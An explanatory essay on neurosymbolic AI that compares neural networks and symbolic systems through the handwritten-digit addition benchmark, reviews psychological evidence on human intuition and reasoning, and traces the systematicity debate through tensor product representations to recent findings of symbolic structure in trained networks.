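# Joining neural-network intuition with symbolic reasoning: why it is hard, and what inspectable knowledge would require

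## What separates learned intuition from symbolic reasoning?

Researchers in neurosymbolic artificial intelligence try to combine two older ways of building intelligent machines, neural networks and symbolic systems. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns as a large collection of numbers. A symbolic system works through explicit rules, statements or programs that a person can read. Each is strong roughly where the other is weak, but combining them has proved much harder than that suggests. Researchers have been trying since the late 1980s.

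### Networks and rules

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called its weight. To classify a picture, the network takes in the brightness of every pixel. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on their connections, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the outcome to the next layer. The numbers in the last layer are the answer. With random weights that answer is worthless, so a training program adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose or fell a little, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the network gives good answers in a single pass, with no intermediate steps that anyone could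 follow. It is fair to call this ability "learned intuition", as long as the term isn't taken to imply inner experience.

A symbol is a discrete mark such as "7", "+" or "daughter". Any two marks are either the same symbol or different ones, and a symbolic system combines them by explicit rules. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 feature in Scientific American, gives an example from Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense. A program can infer that seeing your child would make you smile from two rules: people love their children, and seeing someone you love makes you smile. Anyone can check each step. Often, though, many rules apply at once, or many moves in a game are legal, and the program has to search, trying one alternative after another until something works. Search takes up most of a symbolic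 system's computing time.

### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small task that illustrates the difference. Given two images, each of one handwritten digit, a system must return the sum of the digits. Pictures of a 3 and a 5 should give 8. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Each training example is labeled only with the sum, not with the individual digits. Researchers like the task because it combines one perception step with one arithmetic step and involves almost nothing else.

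A pure neural network can treat the problem as classification. Its last layer has one output for each of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and gradient descent trains it to pick the right one. This works for single digits, though Manhaeve and colleagues found that their network learned more slowly and ended less accurate than a hybrid. The weakness is that training treats the sums as unrelated labels, ignoring that 8 is close to 7. Some sums are also rare. Only one of the hundred possible pairs of digits adds up to 0, while ten add up to 9, and the imbalance grows with more images. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) identifies this imbalance as the reason the five-image version is particularly hard for deep learning.

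Longer numbers make the problem far worse. Two four-digit numbers have 19,999 possible sums, and each example uses eight pictures. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the usual way of making the examples, which is to shuffle the pictures and deal them into the digit positions. This yields only 7,500 examples from 60,000 pictures, so most of the possible sums never appear in training. The accuracies below are medians of ten runs from *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), which compared a pure neural network with a hybrid that has the rules of addition built in.

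| Digits in each number | Possible sums | Examples from 60,000 pictures | Pure network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 30,000 | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 199 | 15,000 | 79.4% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 1,999 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 19,999 | 7,500 | 0.0% | 91.8% |

The result of zero comes from a small network that starts with random weights and learns only from sums. It does not show how all neural networks would perform, and language models are a separate case because they train on enormous amounts of written arithmetic.

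A pure rule system has the opposite problem. A few lines of code can add numbers of any length without error, but here the program fails before it reaches the addition, because it must first recognize each digit from a grid of 784 brightness values. Someone would have to write rules for which grids show a 3. People slant their digits, cross their sevens and leave their fours open or closed, and every exception requires another rule.

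The hybrid divides the work. A network takes one picture and returns ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. A single line of logic then states that two pictures have the sum Z if the first shows some digit A, the second shows some digit B, and Z equals A plus B. The network's share of the task shrinks to reading one digit, and that share stays the same size however long the numbers get. Correcting the network through the rule, when only the sum is known, takes some mathematics, but it works: *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports about 97% accuracy on individual digits for a network that trained on sums alone. (On other tasks the same method can leave symbols with the wrong meanings.)

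The digit reader can also be reused because it is a separate part. Manhaeve and colleagues trained theirs on single-digit sums, made a small change to the logic program, and tested it on three-digit numbers with no further training. The system still worked, though somewhat less accurately. The pure network could not be used for the longer problem because it has only 19 outputs, one for each possible sum of two digits.

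### Where the hybrid stops

Exact rules can't correct a misread digit. If the network reads a 3 as an 8, the logic correctly adds the 8 and the total is wrong by five. The logic guarantees a correct sum only if every digit is read correctly, which becomes less likely as the number of digits grows. In the table, the hybrid gets 97.9% of single-digit sums right, which requires two correct readings. Four-digit sums require eight, and 0.979 to the fourth power is 91.9%, almost exactly the measured figure. So practically all of the hybrid's decline comes from perception. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) took the task up to sums of 1,024 digits, using a reader that is right 99.5% of the time as a benchmark. Such a reader gets all 1,024 digits right in about 0.6% of cases.

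The other limit is how quickly the number of cases grows. A logic engine that lists every possible sum has ten times as many to consider for each added digit, which is why *Π-NeSy* (2025) describes the computation required by several earlier systems as exponential in the number of digits. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* reports that, with the original addition program, the time per query on a graphics processor grew almost a hundred-thousandfold between one-digit and four-digit numbers. When Konathala and colleagues allowed each method five seconds per training example, three earlier exact methods managed the sum of two digits but ran out of time at sixteen.

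Schoolchildren avoid this explosion by adding column by column and carrying. A logic program can do the same, and longer numbers then take little extra time. In the DeepLog experiments, a batch of ten-digit additions took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 5.2 for single digits. But a person had to know the method and program it, and most problems have no such shortcut. CASPER instead fixes one output at a time, moving each to the nearest permitted value, which let it finish the 1,024-digit case. Its preparatory step can still grow exponentially when the constraints link many variables.

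### Strengths, weaknesses and the black box

The same trade-offs appear at full scale. Networks can learn from raw, unorganised data, but they need a lot of it. Scientific American quotes the researcher Jiayuan Mao on a task that involves answering questions about the positions of coloured objects in a scene. Mao says a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while a hybrid needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. The hybrid needs fewer examples because a person supplied some of the knowledge in advance. It loses this advantage when nobody can supply that knowledge or when the supplied rules are false.

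Encoding knowledge by hand for a symbolic system takes a lot of work. Cyc has grown to more than 25 million axioms over four decades and still doesn't cover all of common sense. Asim Munawar of IBM, interviewed in 2022 for *Neurosymbolic AI* in Communications of the ACM, said of encoding all human knowledge by hand: "That has been tried and failed." Search also takes a lot of computation. Go has around 10^170 positions, far too many to examine, and AlphaGo, Google's Go program, beat a grandmaster by using a neural network to pick out the few moves worth exploring.

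Learned intuition and symbolic reasoning are both brittle, but they fail in different ways. A network can fail on an input unlike its training data, or on an image altered too slightly for a person to notice. Rules fail on exceptions. For example, not everyone loves their children, so a system that reasons strictly from the rule that people do will reach false conclusions by valid steps. In the Scientific American feature, the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling called turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", but also valued symbols for carrying knowledge from one situation to another.

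Calling a neural network a "black box" means that its full mechanism is available but a usable explanation is not. The digit reader in DeepProbLog has about 44,000 weights. Anyone could print and check them all, but a reader could not work out from them which sevens the network mistakes for ones. No single weight stands for "has a loop at the top". Each weight's effect depends on the other weights and on the picture, so the practical way to find out what the network does with an image is to run it. The addition rule, by contrast, is one line, from which a reader can predict the result for any pair of digits, including pairs nobody has tried. A hybrid is therefore only partly readable, and in this example the opaque part makes the mistakes. How much this matters is in dispute. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told Communications of the ACM that explainability is a "non-issue".

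### A short history

Symbolic methods dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s. Their greatest commercial success was the expert system, a program of if-then rules that engineers derived from long interviews with specialists. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections with about 450 rules, did as well as some experts and better than junior doctors. Such programs were costly to maintain and failed outside their narrow domains, and by the end of the 1980s funding had largely disappeared. Neural networks are nearly as old as the symbolic tradition, and the modern way of training them spread after 1986, but for decades they lacked the data and computing power to do much. Around 2012, networks running on graphics processors began to outperform other methods at image recognition, and within a few years they were also the dominant approach to speech recognition and translation.

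Work on hybrid systems continued in parallel but drew little attention. A system called KBANN was inserting rules into networks and extracting them again in 1994, and the field has held regular workshops since 2005. Publications rose steeply from about 2021. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members in 2025 whether neural networks alone would reach human-level intelligence, the vast majority said no. But Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, argues that methods using more data and computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight, and that adding hand-crafted symbols is "probably a mistake". LeCun objects on more technical grounds that gradient descent needs every component to respond smoothly to small changes, which discrete symbols do not.

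### Two meanings of "neurosymbolic"

Whether the hybrid programme has succeeded depends a good deal on what one counts as a hybrid. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, give a strict definition. A neurosymbolic model has a logical language and a belief function, usually a neural network, and inference means computing

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a statement, such as "the sum is 8", and ω is one complete way the symbols might turn out, such as "the first digit is 3 and the second is 5". The logic function l is 1 if the statement holds in that case and 0 if it does not, though some logics allow values in between. The belief function b is the weight the network gives to the case, and the integral adds up the product of l and b over all cases. Two digits give 100 cases, nine of which sum to 8, so the result is the total probability of those nine. DeepProbLog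 fits this form, as do about two dozen other systems that De Smet and De Raedt list. The formula separates the neural part from the symbolic part less sharply than it seems to, because the belief function need not be a neural network and the "logic" can itself be neural. De Smet and De Raedt concede that allowing neural "logic" reopens the question of what makes a system symbolic.

The loose definition of neurosymbolic AI covers nearly any system that combines a neural network with conventional software. In April 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of pure deep learning, applied it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He points out that the core of the product contains a large if-then conditional with 486 branch points, and concludes that the tool is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scale.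 On this view, a language model that calls a piece of code already relies on symbolic AI for part of its work. Establishing the causal claim would require running the same model with and without the surrounding program, and running weaker models inside the same program.

*A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, covers work up to mid-2026 and uses a definition that falls between these positions. To count as neurosymbolic, a system must have an explicit symbolic representation whose operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. Tool calling alone does not qualify, and neither does reasoning written out in ordinary language. A model that writes a formal query, program or proof qualifies if an explicit procedure then runs or checks it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing machine-checkable mathematical proofs,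 is neurosymbolic by this test, although it does not compute De Smet and De Raedt's integral in any obvious way.

Evidence for one of these meanings carries over poorly to another. A coding agent's commercial success is weak evidence that a logic engine can train together with a network on a problem larger than digit addition. Similarly, a perfect score on digit addition would not show that coding agents get their abilities from symbols.

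## Do people really combine the two fluidly?

One argument for hybrids is that the human brain already is one. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at MIT, made this case in a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He bets that the young Galileo could catch an apple his father threw him, because a neural network in the boy's brain had learned how thrown apples move. A dog does the same with a tennis ball. But when Galileo got older, he realized he could describe the apple's flight with a formula, "Y equals X squared, a parabola." The formula was much simpler than the network, eventually more accurate, and easy to share. Tegmark thinks something similar happens in conversation, when people put what they have learned from experience into words. He argues that if brains process information and can do this, machines should be able to do it too. His proposal for making AI safe depends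 on machines having this ability.

The interview's claim is that people "put the two together in a useful way". If the combination were also fluid, people could say what their skills consist of, hearing a rule would improve a skill, and careful reasoning would take over when intuition failed. Psychologists have tested all three, and some of the results that fit this description least well come from ball catching itself.

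### What a catcher knows

A thrown ball keeps roughly the same horizontal speed while gravity pulls it down faster and faster, so it follows a parabola. Calculating where it will land takes a lot of information. *Embodied Heuristics* lists the ball's launch angle, speed, mass and air friction, and even that leaves out wind and spin. The biologist Richard Dawkins supposed that something equivalent to this calculation happens subconsciously, and Tegmark's network that predicts the apple's path is a similar idea.

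The leading theory of catching is simpler. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, describe how people run for a ball coming straight toward them. They adjust their speed so that their angle of gaze above the horizontal keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will land in front of them and they need to move forward faster. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over their heads. This method gets them to the landing point at the same moment as the ball, without predicting where that point is.

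Some school physics shows why this works. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that a ball leaves the thrower's hand at eye height and will reach a stationary catcher's eye after T seconds. At time t, its height above eye level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the catcher is v(T − t), where v is its horizontal speed. Dividing height by distance gives the tangent of the gaze angle α:

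tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt / (2v)

The flight time T cancels out, so the tangent of the angle rises at a constant rate and the angle itself rises at a decreasing rate. If the catcher is standing in the wrong place, the terms don't cancel, and the catcher can tell which way to run from the change in the angle, without knowing g, v or T.

So the parabola describes the ball's path, while the gaze rule describes how a person catches it, which weakens Tegmark's example. Galileo found the parabola by rolling balls down sloping boards, timing them and working out the geometry. He turned those observations into symbols, but he didn't translate the neural network he used to catch an apple.

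Good catchers probably couldn't have supplied the gaze rule. Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they knew whether to run forward or back. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student got the answer wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, which can't be right, because catchers start running before the ball gets there and nothing in their view marks when it does.

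In a second experiment, the researchers explained the angle of gaze and asked 24 students to imagine how it would change for five different throws. Their average accuracy was as high as 98% for some throws, but only 28% for a ball caught at eye level, the case that matters most for the theory. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down, as the ball does. They were just as confident about this as about their correct answers, and skilled players did no better than the rest.

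The third experiment made the question as easy as possible. Nine students caught balls while attending to their gaze, then chose from seven descriptions of how it had just moved. On the catch closest to eye level, one student chose correctly. Six said that the angle rose and then stayed constant, which was fairly close, but two said that it dropped sharply at the end, when video showed that it had kept rising. The sample is small, but reluctance to give a half-known answer doesn't easily explain the errors, because the students stated wrong answers confidently.

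Reed and colleagues suggest that keeping the two kinds of knowledge apart may help. Anyone who ran so that their gaze went up and then down would never catch the ball, so the skill works only if the mistaken theory can't interfere with it.

It is also hard to turn explicit knowledge into intuitive skill. In *How Can People Be so Good at Intercepting Accelerating Objects*, Brenner, Abalo Rodriguez and colleagues (2016) had people tap on targets that sped up or slowed down. Neither advance information about how the next target would slow down nor watching several targets without tapping reduced their errors. They improved by trying, missing and trying again with the same deceleration, which is closer to how a neural network learns than to following a rule.

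### Explaining one's own choices

People also misreport the causes of simple judgments. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by applying a general theory of what makes people like things, rather than by observing their own minds. The explanation is still correct when the theory happens to be true.

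The catching results fit this account. When a ball lands short, the catcher's gaze does go up and then down, so the mistaken theory gives the right answer. A correct report is thus weak evidence that a person has access to the process they are reporting.

Skill and awareness are at least somewhat related. *Learning to exploit a hidden predictor in skill acquisition* reports an experiment in which people pressed buttons in response to lights or other signals that followed a repeating ten-item sequence. Those who couldn't describe the sequence still got faster, but those who could describe it improved more. Psychologists still argue about how much people learn without any awareness.

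### Chess players and mathematicians

The best evidence that people combine intuition with step-by-step reasoning comes from experts. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. Masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, but better ones. *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity* notes that critics have faulted the study's small sample. De Groot also found that masters could reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

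Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In real middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had an ordinary short-term memory but filled it with familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", while the beginner had to remember pieces one by one. The study had only three players, and its random-board result needs correcting. Sala and Gobet's (2016) meta-analysis of several fields of expertise found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on random material, probably because a few familiar chunks turn up by chance.

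Chunks also suggest moves. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998) describes a cycle in which a familiar pattern brings a promising move to mind, the player imagines making it, and new patterns in the imagined position suggest the next moves. Recognition and calculation alternate at every step, which makes this perhaps the best example of fluid combination in human thinking. Computer simulations suggest that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns. AlphaGo divides the work between its network and its search in a similar way.

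Combining intuition and calculation fluidly takes years of practice, and the skill is narrow. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, a grandmaster facing positions from unfamiliar openings plays only at the level of a master. Intuition can also misdirect the calculation that follows it. Gobet and Simon cite experiments in which players chose a familiar but longer route to checkmate when a shorter, unusual one was available.

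In mathematics, the guess and the proof can be much further apart in time. In the early 1790s the teenage Carl Friedrich Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and guessed that, near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime (ln is the natural logarithm). He had no proof, and Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin each found one only in 1896. Intuition and proof worked together very well here, but they came from different people about a century apart.

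### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists usually discuss this subject in terms of dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous in 2011. The theory usually divides thinking into a fast, effortless "System 1" and a slow, effortful "System 2". System 1 produces answers by default, and System 2 sometimes corrects them.

*Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) illustrates the theory with a choice between two trays of marbles, where drawing a red marble wins a prize. The small tray has one red marble out of ten, and the large tray has nine out of a hundred. The small tray gives better odds, 10% against 9%, but people often pick the large one because nine is more than one. On the standard account, they relied on System 1 and didn't calculate the odds.

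The psychological distinction between System 1 and System 2 is about speed and effort, not the form in which the brain stores knowledge, so it doesn't imply that System 1 is a neural network and System 2 a symbolic program. A human brain is neural networks "all the way down", in the words of the Tegmark interview, so if people do manipulate symbols, they do it with neurons.

People are not very reliable symbolic reasoners, either. In logic, whether a conclusion follows depends only on the form of the argument. If no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, even though that sounds false. The claim that some addictive things are not cigarettes sounds true but doesn't follow from those premises. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people arguments of this kind and asked whether each conclusion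 had to be true if the premises were. The figures below combine three experiments.

| | Conclusion is believable | Conclusion is unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Argument is valid | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Argument is invalid | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

An argument's validity did affect whether people accepted it, but they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Psychologists call this belief bias.

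The selection task, which Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, is harder still. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Typically fewer than one person in ten gets this right, and many choose E and 4. Yet when Richard Griggs and James Cox changed the rule in 1982 to a minimum age for drinking beer, about three-quarters of their participants chose correctly. Researchers disagree about why, partly because catching rule-breakers may be a different task from testing whether a statement is true. Still, the skill people show with the drinking rule does not transfer readily to letters and numbers, although both rules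 have the same conditional form.

### Are there really two systems?

De Neys accepts that people both intuit and deliberate, but disputes that some answers can be reached only by deliberating. If that were so, preventing deliberation should make correct answers to problems like the marble one very rare. In a large study that De Neys cites, time pressure and similar constraints reduced accuracy only from 62% to 52%. Other experiments ask people for an immediate answer, often while they hold something in memory, and then let them think again for as long as they like. People who end up with the correct answer usually gave it the first time. Even those who get such problems wrong tend to be slower and less confident than they are on versions where intuition and logic agree.

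De Neys also sees a paradox in the supposed switch between systems. If System 2 switches on when its answer conflicts with System 1's, it must have worked out its answer before it switched on. Running both systems all the time would avoid the paradox but waste the effort that fast thinking is supposed to save.

De Neys's alternative is to put the conflict inside intuition. Years of schooling and practice make some logical answers automatic, so a problem can bring two competing intuitions to mind, with strengths I₁ and I₂ between 0 and 1. The person's uncertainty is then

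U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation starts when U passes some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, U is 0.4 and the person answers at once, whether or not the stronger intuition is correct. With strengths of 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. Thinking changes the strengths, and it ends when U drops below the threshold again. This would explain why careful reasoning so often fails to rescue people from a confident mistake, because nothing signals that they need it.

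The model is a sketch, and nobody has an independent way to measure these strengths. De Neys also concedes that no experiment can completely rule out a little quick deliberation. Feiman (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, arguing that researchers learn little about how either of two mental processes works by itself from watching one interfere with the other.

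Other critics reject the whole classification. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh dispute the common assumption that mental processes come in two bundles, one conscious, intentional, controllable and inefficient, and the other with the opposite features. They argue that nobody has shown these features to go together. Defenders of the theory, including De Neys, replied that it needs only one defining difference between the two types of process. In a follow-up letter, *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a distinction unconnected to speed, effort or awareness would predict nothing, and quoted several of the defenders describing the same bundles they had said the theory didn't need.

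Melnikoff and Bargh seem to have the stronger argument, at least against the popular version of the theory. If human thinking doesn't divide into an intuitive part and a logical part, then copying the brain would not mean connecting a neural network to a separate logic engine.

### Reasoning without words

The symbols people write down may also differ from what they reason with. In 2024 Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed the evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Brain imaging shows that a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, is active when people understand or produce language but largely quiet when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems, which engage other areas. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still do sums, reason about causes and play chess.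 Gobet and Simon likewise report that players' chess suffers little when their verbal memory is kept busy, but does suffer when their visual memory or general attention is occupied.

These findings suggest that putting a thought into words converts it from one form to another, and that something can be lost in the process. The catchers in Reed's experiments knew the words "up" and "down" but still used them wrongly. The findings don't show that reasoning is free of symbols, since the brain could have an internal code that isn't English or Dutch. The patients also learned arithmetic and chess before they lost their language.

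### What the human example proves

Tegmark's argument requires that one physical system can both learn from examples and work with explicit symbols, and people show that this is possible. They also show that someone can write down part of a skill. The gaze rule, for example, fits in a sentence, and anyone can check it against film of a catch. But researchers found it by measuring catchers for decades, not from catchers' own descriptions of what they do.

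The rule also covers only part of the skill, which is running forward or back for a ball thrown straight at the catcher. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* found that it could not explain how players know that a ball is beyond their reach. Nobody has written down a chess master's tens of thousands of patterns in a form that would let a beginner play like a master. Some of that knowledge may have no short description, and Galileo's finding a short formula for something that happened to have one gives no reason to expect otherwise.

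## Can a neural network hold symbols at all?

If the brain can hold symbols, then some kind of network can, but it is harder to see how an artificial one could. An artificial network stores everything between its input and output as vectors, which are lists of numbers, whereas a sentence or formula has parts in particular places. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether vectors can capture this structure. There is now good evidence that trained networks do capture it, though only approximately.

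### The argument from systematicity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case against networks in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", and that anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. They called this systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorizing a phrase book wouldn't have it. They might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers can say both because they build both sentences from the same words by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts must also have reusable parts.

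Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar argument about inference. They said it would be very strange to meet someone who could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or the reverse. This argument is weaker than the one about sentences, because Wason's card task showed that how well people reason with a rule depends on its subject as well as its form. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that behavior depends on memory, attention and many other things as well as the underlying ability.

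In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, a single unit or pattern of activity stood for a whole thought, and nothing tied the unit for one thought to the unit for the same thought with the roles reversed. A researcher could build a network with both units, but could just as easily build one with only the first. Adding units such as "John as the one who loves" wouldn't help, because that unit would have no more in common with "John as the one who is loved" than with "has a handle". Fodor and Pylyshyn also didn't think it was enough to point out that a particular network happened to be systematic. They wanted to know what would make networks systematic.

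They did accept that a network could run a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits run a program. But then the symbols would explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a symbol system offers no alternative to symbols.

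### Binding words to positions

Paul Smolensky replied that networks that spread each representation over many units could have the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted. He introduced his method, the tensor product representation, in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and set it out at length in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

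Binding means recording which element fills which position. Adding vectors is the simplest way to combine them, but it loses this information. For example, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" differ only in who is chasing whom, so we can ignore the vector for "chase". If the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for dogs is (0, 1), both sentences give the sum (1, 1), which records which animals are present but not which one is doing the chasing.

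Smolensky solves this by giving the positions vectors too. Here subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). The words are "fillers" and the positions are "roles". Binding a filler to a role means multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role and writing the results in a grid, with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. This grid is the outer product, or tensor product, written ⊗. The sum of the grids for all the pairs represents the sentence. In the table, a slash separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

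| Sentence | Filler ⊗ subject | Filler ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 0) / (0, 0) | (0, 0) / (0, 1) | (1, 0) / (0, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (0, 0) / (1, 0) | (0, 1) / (0, 0) | (0, 1) / (1, 0) |

The two sentences now have different representations, and multiplying a grid by a role vector recovers the filler. To find the subject of "cats chase dogs", we multiply each row by the subject's role vector, (1, 0), number by number, and add up the products in that row. The top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), which is cats. The same calculation on the other grid gives (0, 1), which is dogs.

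These roles are simple enough for a person to read the grid directly, but the method also works when they aren't. Suppose subject is (0.6, 0.8) and object is (0.8, −0.6). "Cats chase dogs" becomes (0.6, 0.8) / (0.8, −0.6), in which no single number means "subject". Multiplying by the subject vector still gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 for the top row and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the bottom row, so the answer is again cats. Multiplying by the role vector works here because the two roles are at right angles and have length 1. If the roles are only independent, meaning that no role is a combination of the others, a slightly different vector recovers the filler exactly. If there are too many roles for them all to be independent, the answers gradually become noisy.

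The general formula allows for one more step:

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler, rᵢ is the vector for its role, and Σ means adding up all the pairs. W is a fixed table of weights that stretches and rotates the sum into a vector of whatever length the network uses, and b is a fixed vector added at the end. The result, E, can look like a meaningless list of numbers and still have this structure.

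This explains much of systematicity. A system that has vectors for the two animals and the two roles can represent both sentences, and it uses the same vector for cats in each. The tensor product method also needs far fewer vectors than storing one for every pairing of word and role. With 10,000 words and 100 roles, it needs 10,100 vectors instead of a million.

Horgan and Tienson's collection *Connectionism and the Philosophy of Mind* printed Smolensky's reply along with a response by Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, subtitled "Why Smolensky's Solution Doesn't Work". Fodor still rejected the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). The dispute was partly about whether the parts of a tensor product are present in it as separate parts. A written sentence contains the word "cats", and a program can find that word and act on it. In Smolensky's sum, the numbers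 for "cats as subject" have merged with all the others, so perhaps only the total affects what the network does next.

Smolensky's mathematics also left open whether ordinary training would produce a network that holds symbols. It showed only how someone could design one. In 1990 Smolensky conceded that the learning methods of the day didn't seem powerful enough to produce one.

### Replacing half a network with an equation

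In August 2026, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and a fourth colleague published *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, which looks for tensor products in networks that nobody designed to use them. They explain their method, DISCOVER, with a small network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q.

One half of this network, the encoder, reads the letters and compresses them into a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list using only that vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies from different random starting weights, and all ten reversed every test list correctly. The 64 numbers must therefore record each letter in the list and its position.

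To find out how, the researchers first guess what the roles might be, such as "first letter" and "second letter". They then use gradient descent to fit the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each list. Next, they replace the encoder's vector with the formula's output and pass it to the original decoder, which was never trained on such outputs. If the decoder writes the whole list correctly, the formula has captured the information the decoder needs.

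The best roles gave each letter's position from both ends, for example "second from the left and third from the right". With these, the decoder was right at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Counting only from the right worked nearly as well. Counting only from the left worked badly, which makes sense because the network has to start with the last letter. Giving every letter the same role, which recorded the letters but not their order, also worked badly.

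The formula is quite restrictive, which makes the result more interesting than if it could fit anything. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vector for Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, has to equal the vector for V M Z. Extra adjustable numbers don't guarantee a better fit, either. One set of roles described each letter by its two neighbors, which required 729 roles instead of 21, and it did worse on every kind of network and task.

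McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four kinds of network and three tasks that depend on order. With roles based on positions from both ends, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 97.3% in the other. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. This time the formula that ignored order did reasonably well, so the networks had mostly kept the structure their task required. But the fit was looser, and for one kind of network the best set of roles reached only 87.1%.

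### Language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers produces one vector per token, so there is no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues began with the vector for the period at the end of a sentence, because it can draw on everything before it. They tested seven models with public weights: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. Each had to fit on one graphics processor, so the results don't cover the largest models.

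For each model, the researchers trained a separate reader network to reconstruct the text from the period's vector. The reader reconstructed simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" perfectly, from either the period's vector or the formula's version of it. For more complicated sentences, it did better with the formula's version. It reconstructed 71% of sentences word for word from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the formula's imitations of those vectors. McCoy and colleagues think the model holds a noisy version of the structure and the formula cleans it up. This seems the most natural explanation, because the reader was trained only on the model's own vectors.

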